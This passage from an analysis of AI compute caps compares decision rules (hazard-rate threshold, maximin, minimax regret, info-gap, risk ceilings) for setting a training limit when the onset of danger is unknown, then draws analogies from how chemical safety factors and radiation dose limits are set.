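The build-up of chips and algorithms is the most serious of these dangers, but it depends mostly on how the cap ends. A treaty that raised its limit in steps would avoid much of the jump, and limits on algorithm research would shrink it if they worked. As for cheating, a low cap makes small violations less dangerous. In the running example, a run ten times over a cap of 10^24 has a 2% chance of crossing the onset, while a run ten times over a cap of 10^26 has a 25% chance. But a low cap is also easier to violate secretly, which counts against it.

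Weaker defence is a smaller worry as long as existing models stay in use, since attackers who obey the cap can't get better ones either. The shift towards methods that the cap doesn't count is harder to dismiss. Ivanov's regression suggested that models would keep improving at about half speed even if pre-training stood still, and a strict cap would push more researchers towards those methods. But if the cap were higher, companies would apply the same methods to larger models. The shift therefore makes a low cap less protective than it looks, but it doesn't make a high cap safe.

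Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the risks, partly because governments may do it badly. They would restrict only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. A training cap can meet both conditions if it exempts existing models and is not set far below the level where danger begins. Nobody knows where that level is, so choosing a cap still requires a way to weigh the risk of setting it too low against the risk of setting it too high.

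### Where to stop when the danger is a step

Suppose danger begins at a single unknown level of compute. Let c be the cap in orders of magnitude, F(c) the chance that the onset lies below it, and f(c) the probability density of the onset at c. Each order of magnitude is worth v until training crosses the onset, which causes a loss of L. Assume some developer will train up to the cap.

Now raise the cap by a small amount, dc. If danger has not begun below c, which has probability 1 − F(c), the world gains v × dc. With probability f(c) × dc the onset lies in the newly permitted strip, and the world loses L. The increase is worthwhile while the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and the best cap is where they are equal:

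v × (1 − F(c)) = L × f(c)

f(c) / (1 − F(c)) = v / L

The left side is the hazard rate and the right side is the loss ratio, so the rule is to raise the cap until the two are equal.

*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) studies a similar trade-off for someone drawing down a natural reserve that collapses below an unknown level. They learn nothing more about that level until the reserve reaches a new low. Likewise, if danger begins abruptly at some level of compute, repeating a training run of a size that has already proved safe gives little information about the next size up.

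In the running example (median 10^28 FLOP, standard deviation 1.5 orders of magnitude), the hazard rate is 0.8% per order of magnitude at 10^24 and 3.7% at 10^25. If the loss ratio is 0.01, raising the cap from 10^24 by a tenth of an order of magnitude gains 0.001 × L and adds about 0.0008 × L in expected loss, so it is just worth doing. The same increase from 10^25 adds 0.0037 × L in expected loss, so it is not worth doing. The gain and the added loss are equal at about 10^24.2.

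The table gives the best cap for other loss ratios and standard deviations, all with a median of 10^28.

| Loss ratio per order of magnitude | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^26.3 | 10^25.8 | 10^25.5 |
| 0.01 | 10^25.3 | 10^24.2 | 10^23.1 |
| 0.001 | 10^24.5 | 10^23.0 | 10^21.5 |

In the middle column, the chance that danger begins below the cap is 7% for a loss ratio of 0.1, 0.5% for 0.01 and 0.04% for 0.001. These caps don't account for the larger models that developers have already trained without catastrophe. Including that evidence would raise the caps, sometimes by a lot.

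The rule can also be used in reverse to check someone else's proposal. For a person who accepts the running example's distribution, a cap of 10^24 makes sense if the harm from a catastrophe would be about 130 times the benefit of one more order of magnitude of compute. A cap of 10^27 makes sense only if the harm would be about 3.5 times that benefit. Supporters of a 10^27 cap presumably don't believe the harm would be that small, so they must think danger begins at a higher level, or that licensing and inspection below the cap will catch most of the danger.

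### Which input matters most

The cap moves one for one with the median, so two years of algorithmic progress at threefold per year lower it by 0.95 orders of magnitude. A tenfold change in the loss ratio moves the cap by 1.2 to 1.7 orders at a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard deviation has the strongest effect per unit. At a loss ratio of 0.01, increasing it from 1 to 2 lowers the cap by 2.2 orders. But published central estimates of the onset of danger differ by more than ten orders, so disagreement about the cap probably comes more from the median than from either of the other inputs.

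Greater uncertainty about the compute level where danger begins lowers the cap, because a cautious cap sits in the lower tail of the probability distribution for that level, and a wider distribution puts more probability there. It also makes a very high danger level more likely, but this adds little reason to raise the cap, because the danger level was already almost certain to be above it.

When the loss ratio is above about 0.25, the best cap is close to the median, and greater uncertainty raises it instead of lowering it. With a loss ratio of 0.5, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the best cap from 10^27.5 to 10^28.6. MIRI's advice to be more cautious when uncertainty is greater is therefore right for this kind of uncertainty only if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about four times the value of an order of magnitude of compute. Few people would dispute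 that extinction meets this condition.

For small loss ratios, the shape of the tail matters as much as its width. Suppose someone keeps 90% of their belief in the running distribution and spreads the other 10% evenly from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP, to allow for every model being wrong. At a loss ratio of 0.01, the best cap falls only from 10^24.2 to 10^23.8. At 0.001, the rule would forbid everything above 10^20, because the even spread alone puts a probability of 0.005 on each order of magnitude, which is more than the loss ratio. The bottom row of the table deserves little trust because no one can tell these two distributions apart from data.

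The value of an order of magnitude also depends on how long the cap lasts. Jones's figures imply that people discount the future by about 2% a year after allowing for deaths and births, so the next ten years contain about 18% of the future's total value. If the cap lasted ten years, and safety research made larger runs safe in that time, a loss ratio of 0.01 would become 0.0018, and the best cap would fall to 10^23.3. Without that research, the cap would postpone the danger along with the benefits, so this argument for a lower cap would fail.

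### Whether the asymmetry settles the matter

A common argument for a low cap is that a catastrophe would do so much more harm than delay that no further calculation is needed. A small loss ratio does imply that the cap belongs well below the median onset, but not how far below. A ratio of one in a million, which someone who counts all future generations might defend, would put the cap in the running example at about 10^20.5, roughly one-sixtieth of the compute GPT-3 needed before it could do short sums. If the loss from catastrophe is infinite, the rule allows no compute at all, so anyone who would permit some training is already treating the asymmetry as finite.

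The best cap can also be high despite a large asymmetry, if the evidence about where danger begins is good. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the best cap would still be 10^26.5 even if a catastrophe were a hundred times worse than losing an order of magnitude of compute. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) found a moderate effect of this kind in climate policy, where the possibility of an abrupt and irreversible change lowered the best peak temperature by up to half a degree.

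The argument fails in a different way if a low cap can itself lead to catastrophe. Suppose that each order of magnitude by which negotiators lower the cap adds q to the chance that the agreement collapses and the resulting race ends as badly as a dangerous run. For small chances of collapse, the rule becomes

hazard rate = v / L + q

With v / L at 0.01 and q at one percentage point, the best cap in the running example rises from 10^24.2 to 10^24.6. A worse catastrophe would raise L and shrink v / L toward zero, but q would stay the same, so the best cap would not fall below 10^24.2, or 10^25.2 if q were five percentage points. Nobody has measured q. Someone who fears a collapse of the treaty and someone who fears a dangerous run therefore disagree about two probabilities, and assuming a worse catastrophe would not resolve their disagreement.

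Finally, the asymmetry can disappear. By Bostrom's measure, a person alive today would lose 40 years to a catastrophe and 1,360 years if nobody ever built a safe superintelligence, so a permanent ban would be the larger loss. This comparison is hard to apply to a particular cap, because a cap can be raised and nobody knows how much compute the medical gains would require. But it means that the asymmetry depends on counting future generations, expecting much smaller medical gains, or treating the ban as temporary. Most supporters of a cap hold at least one of those views, and they should say which, because each gives a different loss ratio.

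## Choosing a level when the probabilities cannot be trusted

To raise a cap until the hazard rate equals the loss ratio, a regulator needs a probability for every range of compute in which danger might begin. The most important ranges are in the lower tail, where there is the least evidence. Decision theorists have several rules for people who have to choose but don't trust their probabilities.

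Each rule starts from a list of options, a list of states (the ways the world might turn out to be) and a measure of how bad each combination would be. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) begin with a step that almost nobody disputes: discard any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Choosing among the remaining options is harder. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that situations with a single best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

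### Maximin

Suppose a regulator must choose a cap of 10^24, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP, and thinks that danger begins at 10^25, 10^27 or 10^29. A cap above the onset leads to a catastrophe, with a loss of 100. A cap below the onset leads to a loss of 1 for each order of magnitude between the two, because the world gives up safe runs of those sizes. These invented figures give a loss ratio of 0.01.

| Cap | Cost if onset is 10^25 | Cost if onset is 10^27 | Cost if onset is 10^29 | Highest cost |
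|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 10^28 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Under maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, here a cap of 10^24. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) recounts that the statistician Abraham Wald thought this kind of rule reasonable when no probability distribution is available. Leonard Savage, another founder of the field, called it "ultrapessimistic".

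Maximin can let a very bad state decide the choice even when the choice hardly matters in that state. Suppose we add a state in which a secret project outside the agreement causes the catastrophe whatever the cap is. The world then loses 100, plus 1 for each order of magnitude by which the cap fell short of 10^28. The highest losses for caps of 10^24, 10^26 and 10^28 become 104, 102 and 100, so the regulator would now choose 10^28, the most dangerous cap, to reduce the loss by at most four points in a catastrophe that no cap could prevent.

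Maximin is easier to defend when the regulator is uncertain about what a developer knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator who cannot tell what a firm has learned about a technology's dangers or how much the firm cares about them. The policy with the best worst case is a hard limit on scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, with no charge for staying below it. A firm that holds back has learned something unfavourable or expects to learn more, and society also gains from that caution. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for a fixed tax up to a hard quota. However, the level of the limit depends on the regulator's own probability that the technology is harmful, so the result supports having a cap but doesn't help choose its level.

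### Minimax regret

Savage proposed comparing each option with the best one available in the same state. The difference is the regret:

regret of a cap in a state = its cost − the lowest cost of any cap in that state

The regulator then chooses the cap whose largest regret is smallest.

| Cap | Regret if onset is 10^25 | Regret if onset is 10^27 | Regret if onset is 10^29 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
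| 10^24 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 99 | 0 | 2 | 99 |
| 10^28 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

Minimax regret also leads to a cap of 10^24, and the secret project no longer affects the choice. The regrets it adds are 4, 2 and 0, which don't change the largest regret for any cap.

However, the answer depends almost entirely on the lowest onset the regulator includes. Without the 10^25 column, the largest regrets are 4, 2 and 99, and the choice moves to 10^26. With only 10^29 left, it moves to 10^28. If the regulator instead adds an onset of 10^23 and a cap of 10^22, the choice falls to 10^22. When the onsets are the medians of Cotra's six hypotheses, corrected for six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, the rule gives a cap just under 1.4 × 10^25, the corrected median of her lifetime hypothesis. She gave that hypothesis a weight of only 5%.

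Putting an onset on the list is therefore an implicit judgement about its probability. If p is the probability that the onset is 10^25, choosing a cap of 10^24 over 10^26 saves 99 with probability p and costs 2 otherwise, so the lower cap has the lower expected cost when p is above about 2%. A regulator who lists 10^25 acts as if p were at least that high, and one who omits it acts as if p were lower. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same criticism of planners who use the rule for electricity networks. In their view, these planners replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. For a decision along one dimension, such as the height of a cap, they prove that at most two scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions.

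Manski accepts that the list is subjective but wants evidence to constrain it. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a study of climate policy that used several credible climate models, treated each as possibly correct, and minimised the largest regret across them. Climate models have at least been tested against past weather. Estimates of where danger begins have passed no such test, so it is much harder to say which of them belong on the list.

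A low cap might also be so strict that the agreement collapses. Suppose this happens at 10^24, adding a loss of K wherever danger begins. The largest regret for 10^24 becomes 4 + K. The largest regret for 10^26 falls to 99 − K, because the low cap is now worse by K even when danger begins at 10^25. The two are equal when K is 47.5, so the choice moves to 10^26 only if a collapse would be almost half as bad as a catastrophe. If the regulator is unsure whether a low cap would cause a collapse and lists both possibilities, K has to exceed 95 for the choice to move. Above that, 10^26 and 10^28 tie, because both have a largest regret of 99.

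Adding an option can also change the choice, even if the regulator doesn't choose that option. Let K be 60, so that the regulator chooses 10^26. One delegation then proposes a complete halt to training. It would cost 5 if danger began at 10^25, because everyone would see the need for it, and 80 otherwise, because it would break down. With the halt included, the largest regrets are 64 for 10^24, 95 for 10^26, 99 for 10^28 and 79 for the halt, so the regulator now chooses 10^24.

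Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious. Manski replies that what matters is the effect on welfare, and that when the rule gives a single answer, no other option does better in one state and at least as well in all the others. That seems a fair defence for a planner working alone. But treaty negotiators decide among themselves which options to consider, and Anderson and Zachary prove that anyone can steer the choice to an option that has the lowest cost in some state by proposing a suitably designed alternative.

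### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

A regulator might instead set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, say 1%, and choose the highest cap that stays within it. In the running example, a 1% limit gives a cap of 10^24.5, and a 0.1% limit gives 10^23.4. Engineers and insurers use rules of this kind, and the public can understand them.

The rule ignores the value of the forbidden runs, except to the extent that it influenced the choice of 1%. It also treats a cap as acceptable if there is a 0.9% chance that danger begins below it, and unacceptable if the chance is 1.1%. More seriously, it relies on tail probabilities that the regulator doesn't trust. Raising the standard deviation from 1.5 to 3 lowers the 1% cap from 10^24.5 to 10^21.0.

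### Robust decision making and info-gap analysis

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-range policy problems. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast, simulate it in many possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. Then they revise the policy and test it again.

A small version combines each of the three onsets with three rates of algorithmic progress over two years: none, threefold a year and tenfold a year. A cap of 10^24 avoids a catastrophe in eight of these nine futures, a cap of 10^26 in five and a cap of 10^28 in two. The 10^24 cap fails only when danger begins at 10^25 and algorithms improve tenfold a year, which lowers the onset to 10^23. An analyst might then test a cap that starts at 10^24 and falls by an order of magnitude a year. This cap avoids a catastrophe in all nine futures,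 but developers forgo more training runs.

The method shows a regulator what a cap is vulnerable to, which is more useful than a single number. But eight out of nine is easy to misread as a probability, and the count depends on which futures are on the list. The method also doesn't settle which cap to choose when one is safer and another is more valuable.

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. A cap's robustness is the largest distance from the estimate, in orders of magnitude, within which every possible onset keeps the loss within a set limit. Suppose the best estimate is 10^28 and the highest acceptable loss is 6. A cap of 10^26 fails if the onset is more than two orders below the estimate, so its robustness is 2. A cap of 10^24 prevents catastrophe unless the onset is more than four orders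 below, but it forgoes too much if the onset is more than two orders above, so its robustness is also 2. A cap of 10^25 tolerates an error of three orders in either direction, so the regulator chooses it.

In this example the most robust cap is always the best estimate minus half the acceptable cost, so an estimate of 10^31 would raise the cap to 10^28. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich mainly criticises the method for this dependence on the estimate, because it searches the neighbourhood of a value that its user has called unreliable. Published estimates of the danger onset differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, so the objection seems decisive here.

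### The argument from fog and a cliff

MIRI's image of driving in fog towards a cliff is an argument for a low cap that needs none of these calculations. It has four premises:

1. There is a cliff, meaning that some amount of training compute would produce a catastrophic system.
2. Nobody knows, even roughly, how much compute that is.
3. Going over the edge would be irreversible and far worse than arriving late.
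4. The driver can stop, and stopping is not itself a disaster.

If all four hold, the driver should stop. The comparison is persuasive because, in a car, stopping costs a few minutes.

The claim of near-total ignorance is too strong for training compute, because developers have already completed runs above 10^25 FLOP without, in MIRI's own view, producing a dangerous model. Stopping now would hold training runs at the present frontier. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would push them back below it, which needs a further reason. MIRI has some reasons for going lower. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and companies have begun to say that they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. AI research is a special worry, because a widely available system that could do it would make restrictions on research harder to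 verify.

These are evidence about where danger begins, so the case for 10^24 doesn't rest on uncertainty alone. Besides gambling on 10^24, MIRI is betting that secret research wouldn't make 10^22 FLOP enough to build a superintelligence, because its inspectors would let approved runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement.

The general idea behind the argument is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, but it doesn't settle which measures are cost-effective. Under the strong form, nobody may carry out a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe, which would justify a ban without any estimate of where danger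 begins.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Developing AI might cause a catastrophe, but so might a treaty that collapses into a race, and a ban might block a medical system that would have saved lives. Nobody can show that any of these courses is safe, so the principle forbids all of them. Fist and colleagues try to guard against harm from both AI and its regulation by asking that any intervention have only small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. They also want governments to prepare early because they fear that a political backlash would produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, raises a related worry, that a regulator may delay a technology because it dramatically overestimates the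 probability or severity of a catastrophe.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids paralysis by limiting when the strong form applies. He borrows John Rawls's conditions for using maximin: decision makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He also requires the threats to be credible. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but it is more doubtful that people care little about the gains, since Jones's figures suggested that longer lives could justify a much larger risk than wealth could. Judging which threats are credible is the same problem as deciding which onsets belong in the regret table.

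### Small probabilities of vast losses

Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities concerned ordinary uncertainty. In 2009 he argued that the usual weighing of costs and benefits fails for catastrophic climate change. Suppose that damage follows a bell curve and scientists must estimate its width from limited data. Allowing for errors in the width turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

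For a training cap, the important tail is at low compute. The table compares the running example with a Student t distribution that has the same median, a scale of 1.5 orders of magnitude and three degrees of freedom (an invented choice to represent very little data).

| | Normal distribution | Student t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that danger begins below 10^24 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Chance that danger begins below 10^22 | 0.003% | 1.4% |
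| Best cap at a loss ratio of 0.01 | 10^24.2 | 10^22.8 |
| Best cap at a loss ratio of 0.001 | 10^23.0 | 10^18 |

A single H100 performs 10^18 operations in about 17 minutes. The two distributions look much the same near the median.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's infinity requires special assumptions, in particular that the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The same reasoning would have society spend without limit on every remote catastrophe with a fat tail. Robert Pindyck showed that if the worst loss is finite, a thin-tailed distribution can justify at least as much precaution as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman acknowledged that a finite value for human survival removes the infinity but makes the recommendation depend on that value.

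The critics are right that an infinite expected loss is no use to a regulator, who still has to permit some computing. But the earlier point from Weitzman's argument still holds, that the shape of the tail can move the cap by several orders of magnitude. The best remedy is evidence that rules out the tail. The world has survived many models trained with 10^22 FLOP, so there is good reason to reject both a 1.4% chance of danger below that level and the cap of 10^18.

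### Limiting monthly risk instead of scale

A regulator could also limit the danger directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes that outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the existential risk from each company's work. The government would average their estimates and might forbid more than 1% per company per month. That figure comes from the same worked example as Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which regulation cuts to about 40%, a total shared among three companies. Per hour, 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times the limit that the US aviation regulator sets for catastrophic failures in flight.

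Gan analyses whether a regulator can promise such a ceiling together with a deadline, under which no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country doesn't overtake. The company in Gan's model divides its growing supply of chips between customers, research on more capable systems and safety research. Its capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

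hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard of moving to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. An increase of 0.69 in S halves every later hazard.

Without safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.049, about 1/57 of that, so researchers have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take 17.2. The company has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 more that the deadline allows. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

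Gan also proves that doing a year of safety research first and then following the original development path works when productivity is at least 69% of the central value. By the end of that year the company's chip supply has quadrupled, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. The question is open between 57% and 69%.

In this model, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that leaves companies only 7.7% of their chips for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development means the world spends longer with each dangerous AI model. This result may not apply to a training cap, because Gan's company always reaches the final AI model, while a cap is meant to stop development before the dangerous ones exist.

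The analysis depends on demanding assumptions. It assumes that companies obey, chip supply grows regardless of the rules, the danger ends once the final model arrives, and safety knowledge from weak models protects equally well against strong ones. If half of that knowledge does not carry over, Gan's plan works only when productivity is at least 2.2 times the proven minimum, instead of 1.2 times. The numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. A ceiling is also a loose guarantee, since a company that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would run a 77% chance of catastrophe, although Gan's plan carries far less risk.

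A limit on monthly risk would tighten automatically as algorithms improved, unlike a fixed FLOP limit. But inspectors can count FLOP, while assessors would have to estimate a small probability of something that has never happened. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a hostile government could abuse the system. So a risk limit would still depend on untrustworthy probabilities, and assessors would have to produce new ones every month.

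Gan's guarantee has the same weakness as the regret table, because it must hold at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses minimax regret, choosing the division of chips with the smallest worst-case regret across 13 possible safety technologies without assigning them probabilities. Better evidence would help more than a different decision rule. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who could rule out anything below the central productivity, instead of anything below 69% of it, would cut customers' loss from 13% to 4.1% of five years of AI services.

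## How limits were set for chemicals, radiation and warming without a known harm threshold

Regulators of chemicals, radiation and greenhouse gases have also had to choose a number without knowing where harm begins. Toxicologists divide a dose that did no visible harm to animals by a safety factor. Radiation regulators assume no dose is entirely safe and decide how much risk to accept. Governments agreed on a limit for global warming, and scientists then worked out how much carbon dioxide it allows.

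### Chemicals: dividing a dose that did no visible harm

To set a limit for a food additive, toxicologists usually start by feeding groups of rats or mice different daily doses, often for most of the animals' lives, and comparing each group with a control group that gets none. The highest dose that causes no detectable harm is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Toxicologists state doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight so they can apply results from rats to people.

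A regulator then divides the NOAEL by a safety factor to get the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk:

ADI = NOAEL ÷ safety factor

The usual factor is 100, which Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 1954. Early defenders gave different reasons for it, including the difficulty of estimating how much people eat and the possibility that chemicals in the diet reinforce each other. Dourson and Stara (1983) observed that most of these reasons come down to differences between species and differences among people, so the 100 can be read more simply as a factor of 10 for each.

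Toxicologists later split each 10 again. In the World Health Organization's version, the factor for differences between species is 4 for how the body absorbs and clears the chemical, times 2.5 for how sensitive the tissues are. The factor for differences between people is about 3.2 times 3.2. If studies show that people absorb and clear a chemical just as rats do, an assessor can replace the 4 with 1, and the total falls from 100 to 25. Regulators also add factors when the evidence is weak, for instance up to 10 if even the lowest dose in the study did harm.

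Long-term studies of the sweetener aspartame found no harm in rats at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. An international expert committee divided this by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake (ADI) of 40 milligrams per kilogram. A 70-kilogram person could therefore have 2,800 milligrams a day, the amount in 9 to 14 cans of diet drink. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, on limited evidence. The expert committee reviewed the evidence that year and kept the ADI at 40. The FDA's ADI is 50.

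### Replacing the observed dose with a curve

The NOAEL has to be one of the doses the experimenter chose. It also tends to be higher in small studies, which are more likely to miss harm. If a dose makes none of 10 animals ill, the true risk at that dose could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If it makes none of 50 ill, the risk could be as high as 6%.

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose, which uses all the dose groups. The assessor fits a curve to the data and finds the dose that produces a small, chosen increase in harm, often 10%. A simple curve is

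chance of harm at dose d = 1 − e^(−b × d)

where b is the number that makes the curve fit best. The chance of harm reaches 10% when b × d is 0.105, so the benchmark dose is 0.105 ÷ b. To allow for error in the fit, the assessor divides the lower confidence limit of the benchmark dose, not the benchmark dose itself, by the safety factor.

The table applies both methods to two invented studies of the same chemical, in which animals get 0, 10, 30 or 100 milligrams per kilogram a day.

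| | 50 animals per dose | 10 animals per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Animals harmed at 0, 10, 30 and 100 mg/kg | 0, 1, 3 and 10 | 0, 0, 1 and 2 |
| NOAEL | 30 mg/kg | 100 mg/kg |
| Benchmark dose (10% harmed) | 48 mg/kg | 45 mg/kg |
| Lower 95% limit of the benchmark dose | 32 mg/kg | 20 mg/kg |
| Daily intake from the NOAEL | 0.3 mg/kg | 1 mg/kg |
| Daily intake from the benchmark dose | 0.32 mg/kg | 0.20 mg/kg |

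In the larger study, 30 milligrams counts as the NOAEL even though it harmed 3 animals in 50, because a difference that small could easily be chance. In the smaller study, harm to 2 animals in 10 could also be chance, so the highest dose counts as the NOAEL. Using fewer animals more than triples the permitted intake under the NOAEL method but cuts it by more than a third under the benchmark method. The benchmark method therefore gives a company that wants a higher limit a reason to pay for a larger study.

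European and American regulators now prefer the benchmark dose where the data allow it. The method still depends on the choice of curve, and in 2022 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended averaging over many curves instead of picking one.

### Chemicals with no assumed safe dose

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators generally assume that no dose is entirely safe. In 1958, Congress prohibited, in any amount, food additives that cause cancer in animals. The FDA used this law in January 2025 to withdraw the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats by a mechanism that the agency says does not occur in humans.

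In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, of the US National Cancer Institute, suggested "virtual safety" instead, a dose whose risk is so small that society can ignore it. They proposed a risk of one in 100 million. American regulators later often used one in a million. To find that dose, an assessor draws a straight line from the lower limit of the benchmark dose down to zero. In the larger invented study, 32 milligrams carries a risk of 10%, so 0.00032 milligrams carries a risk of one in a million. The safety factor of 100 gave a limit of 0.32 milligrams, a thousand times higher. Both limits use the same animal data and differ because of an assumption about untested doses.

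In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable intake of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, by a factor of 20,000, citing evidence of effects on the immune system in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with EFSA's reading of the evidence and proposed a limit a thousand times higher. A safety factor of 100 cannot be relied on to cover a kind of harm that earlier studies did not look for.

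Courts can also reject a regulator's methods. In September 2026 a US appeals court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on the solvent methylene chloride. According to National Law Review's *Chemicals Regulations, Waste & Recycling, Nuclear + Environmental Innovation* (2026), the court questioned approaches to risk assessment that the agency also uses in other chemical rules, so the decision may affect those rules too.

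### What a compute cap can borrow from toxicology

Toxicologists can give rats a hundred times the dose they would allow a person, so a wrong guess harms only the rats. AI developers have no comparable substitute to test. If they train a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and it is, they have already created a dangerous model. Secure facilities reduce that risk but don't remove it. Toxicologists have also checked their tenfold safety factors against many chemicals for which they have both animal and human data. AI has no such record, because nobody has predicted where an AI system would become dangerous and then observed it.

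Dividing a safety margin into named parts, as toxicologists do, would also work well for a compute cap, because new evidence could then change one part without reopening the rest. The parts might cover better algorithms or gains after training. The sizes of toxicology's factors don't carry over, because the difference between rats and people gives no reason to think a hundredfold margin is right for FLOP.

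The benchmark dose method carries over in part. It needs data on harm, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes at different levels of compute. But toxicologists often fit the curve to an early sign of harm, such as a change in liver enzymes, and AI evaluators could do the same with a measurable ability. They might fit a curve relating training compute to the chance that a model completes one of AISI's simulated network attacks, choose an acceptable chance, and set the cap at the lower confidence limit on the compute that produces it. Developers would have to train several models of different sizes with the same methods and submit them to the same tests, which few have reason to do now. As with chemicals, thin evidence would lower the cap, because it would widen the confidence interval.

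### Radiation: a straight line down to zero

Very high doses of radiation burn the skin and destroy bone marrow. These effects appear only above a threshold dose, so regulators can set a limit some distance below the threshold. Cancer is different, because radiation raises the chance of cancer instead of causing it reliably. The linear no-threshold model, which most regulators use, assumes that the extra chance is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

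extra chance of fatal cancer = about 5% × dose in sieverts

The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does to the body. Most everyday doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. Under the model, 1 mSv causes a fatal cancer in about one in 20,000 people exposed, and 20 mSv in about one in 1,000.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, recommends that members of the public receive at most 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from regulated sources. For workers it recommends an average of at most 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the public limit but has kept 50 mSv a year for workers. A worker who received the full limit every year for 40 years would have an extra 4% chance of fatal cancer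 under the ICRP's recommendation and an extra 10% under the US rule.

None of these limits marks the point where harm begins. When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. It had to estimate how quickly cancer risk rises with dose and judge how much risk was acceptable, but it did not need to know a dose below which radiation is harmless.

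Since the 1950s the ICRP has also advised keeping doses well below the dose limit, first as low as "practicable" and later as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). A nuclear plant that could halve its workers' doses with a cheap shield has to install it, even if every worker is already under the limit, but it may leave out an expensive shield that would prevent only a tiny dose.

### Why the dispute over low doses continues

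Most of the evidence for the linear model comes from people who received large doses, especially atomic bomb survivors. Their cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, the effect is too small to separate from ordinary cancer, which is common. The NRC cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers).

To estimate roughly how large the problem is, suppose researchers compare an exposed group with an unexposed group of the same size, follow both until everyone has died, and want an 80% chance of detecting the extra cancers that the linear model predicts.

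| Dose | Extra cancer deaths | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 5% | about 1,100 |
| 100 mSv | 0.5% | about 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 0.05% | about 10 million |

Detecting an effect at a tenth of the dose requires studying about a hundred times as many people, and few populations are large enough for researchers to determine what happens at 10 mSv.

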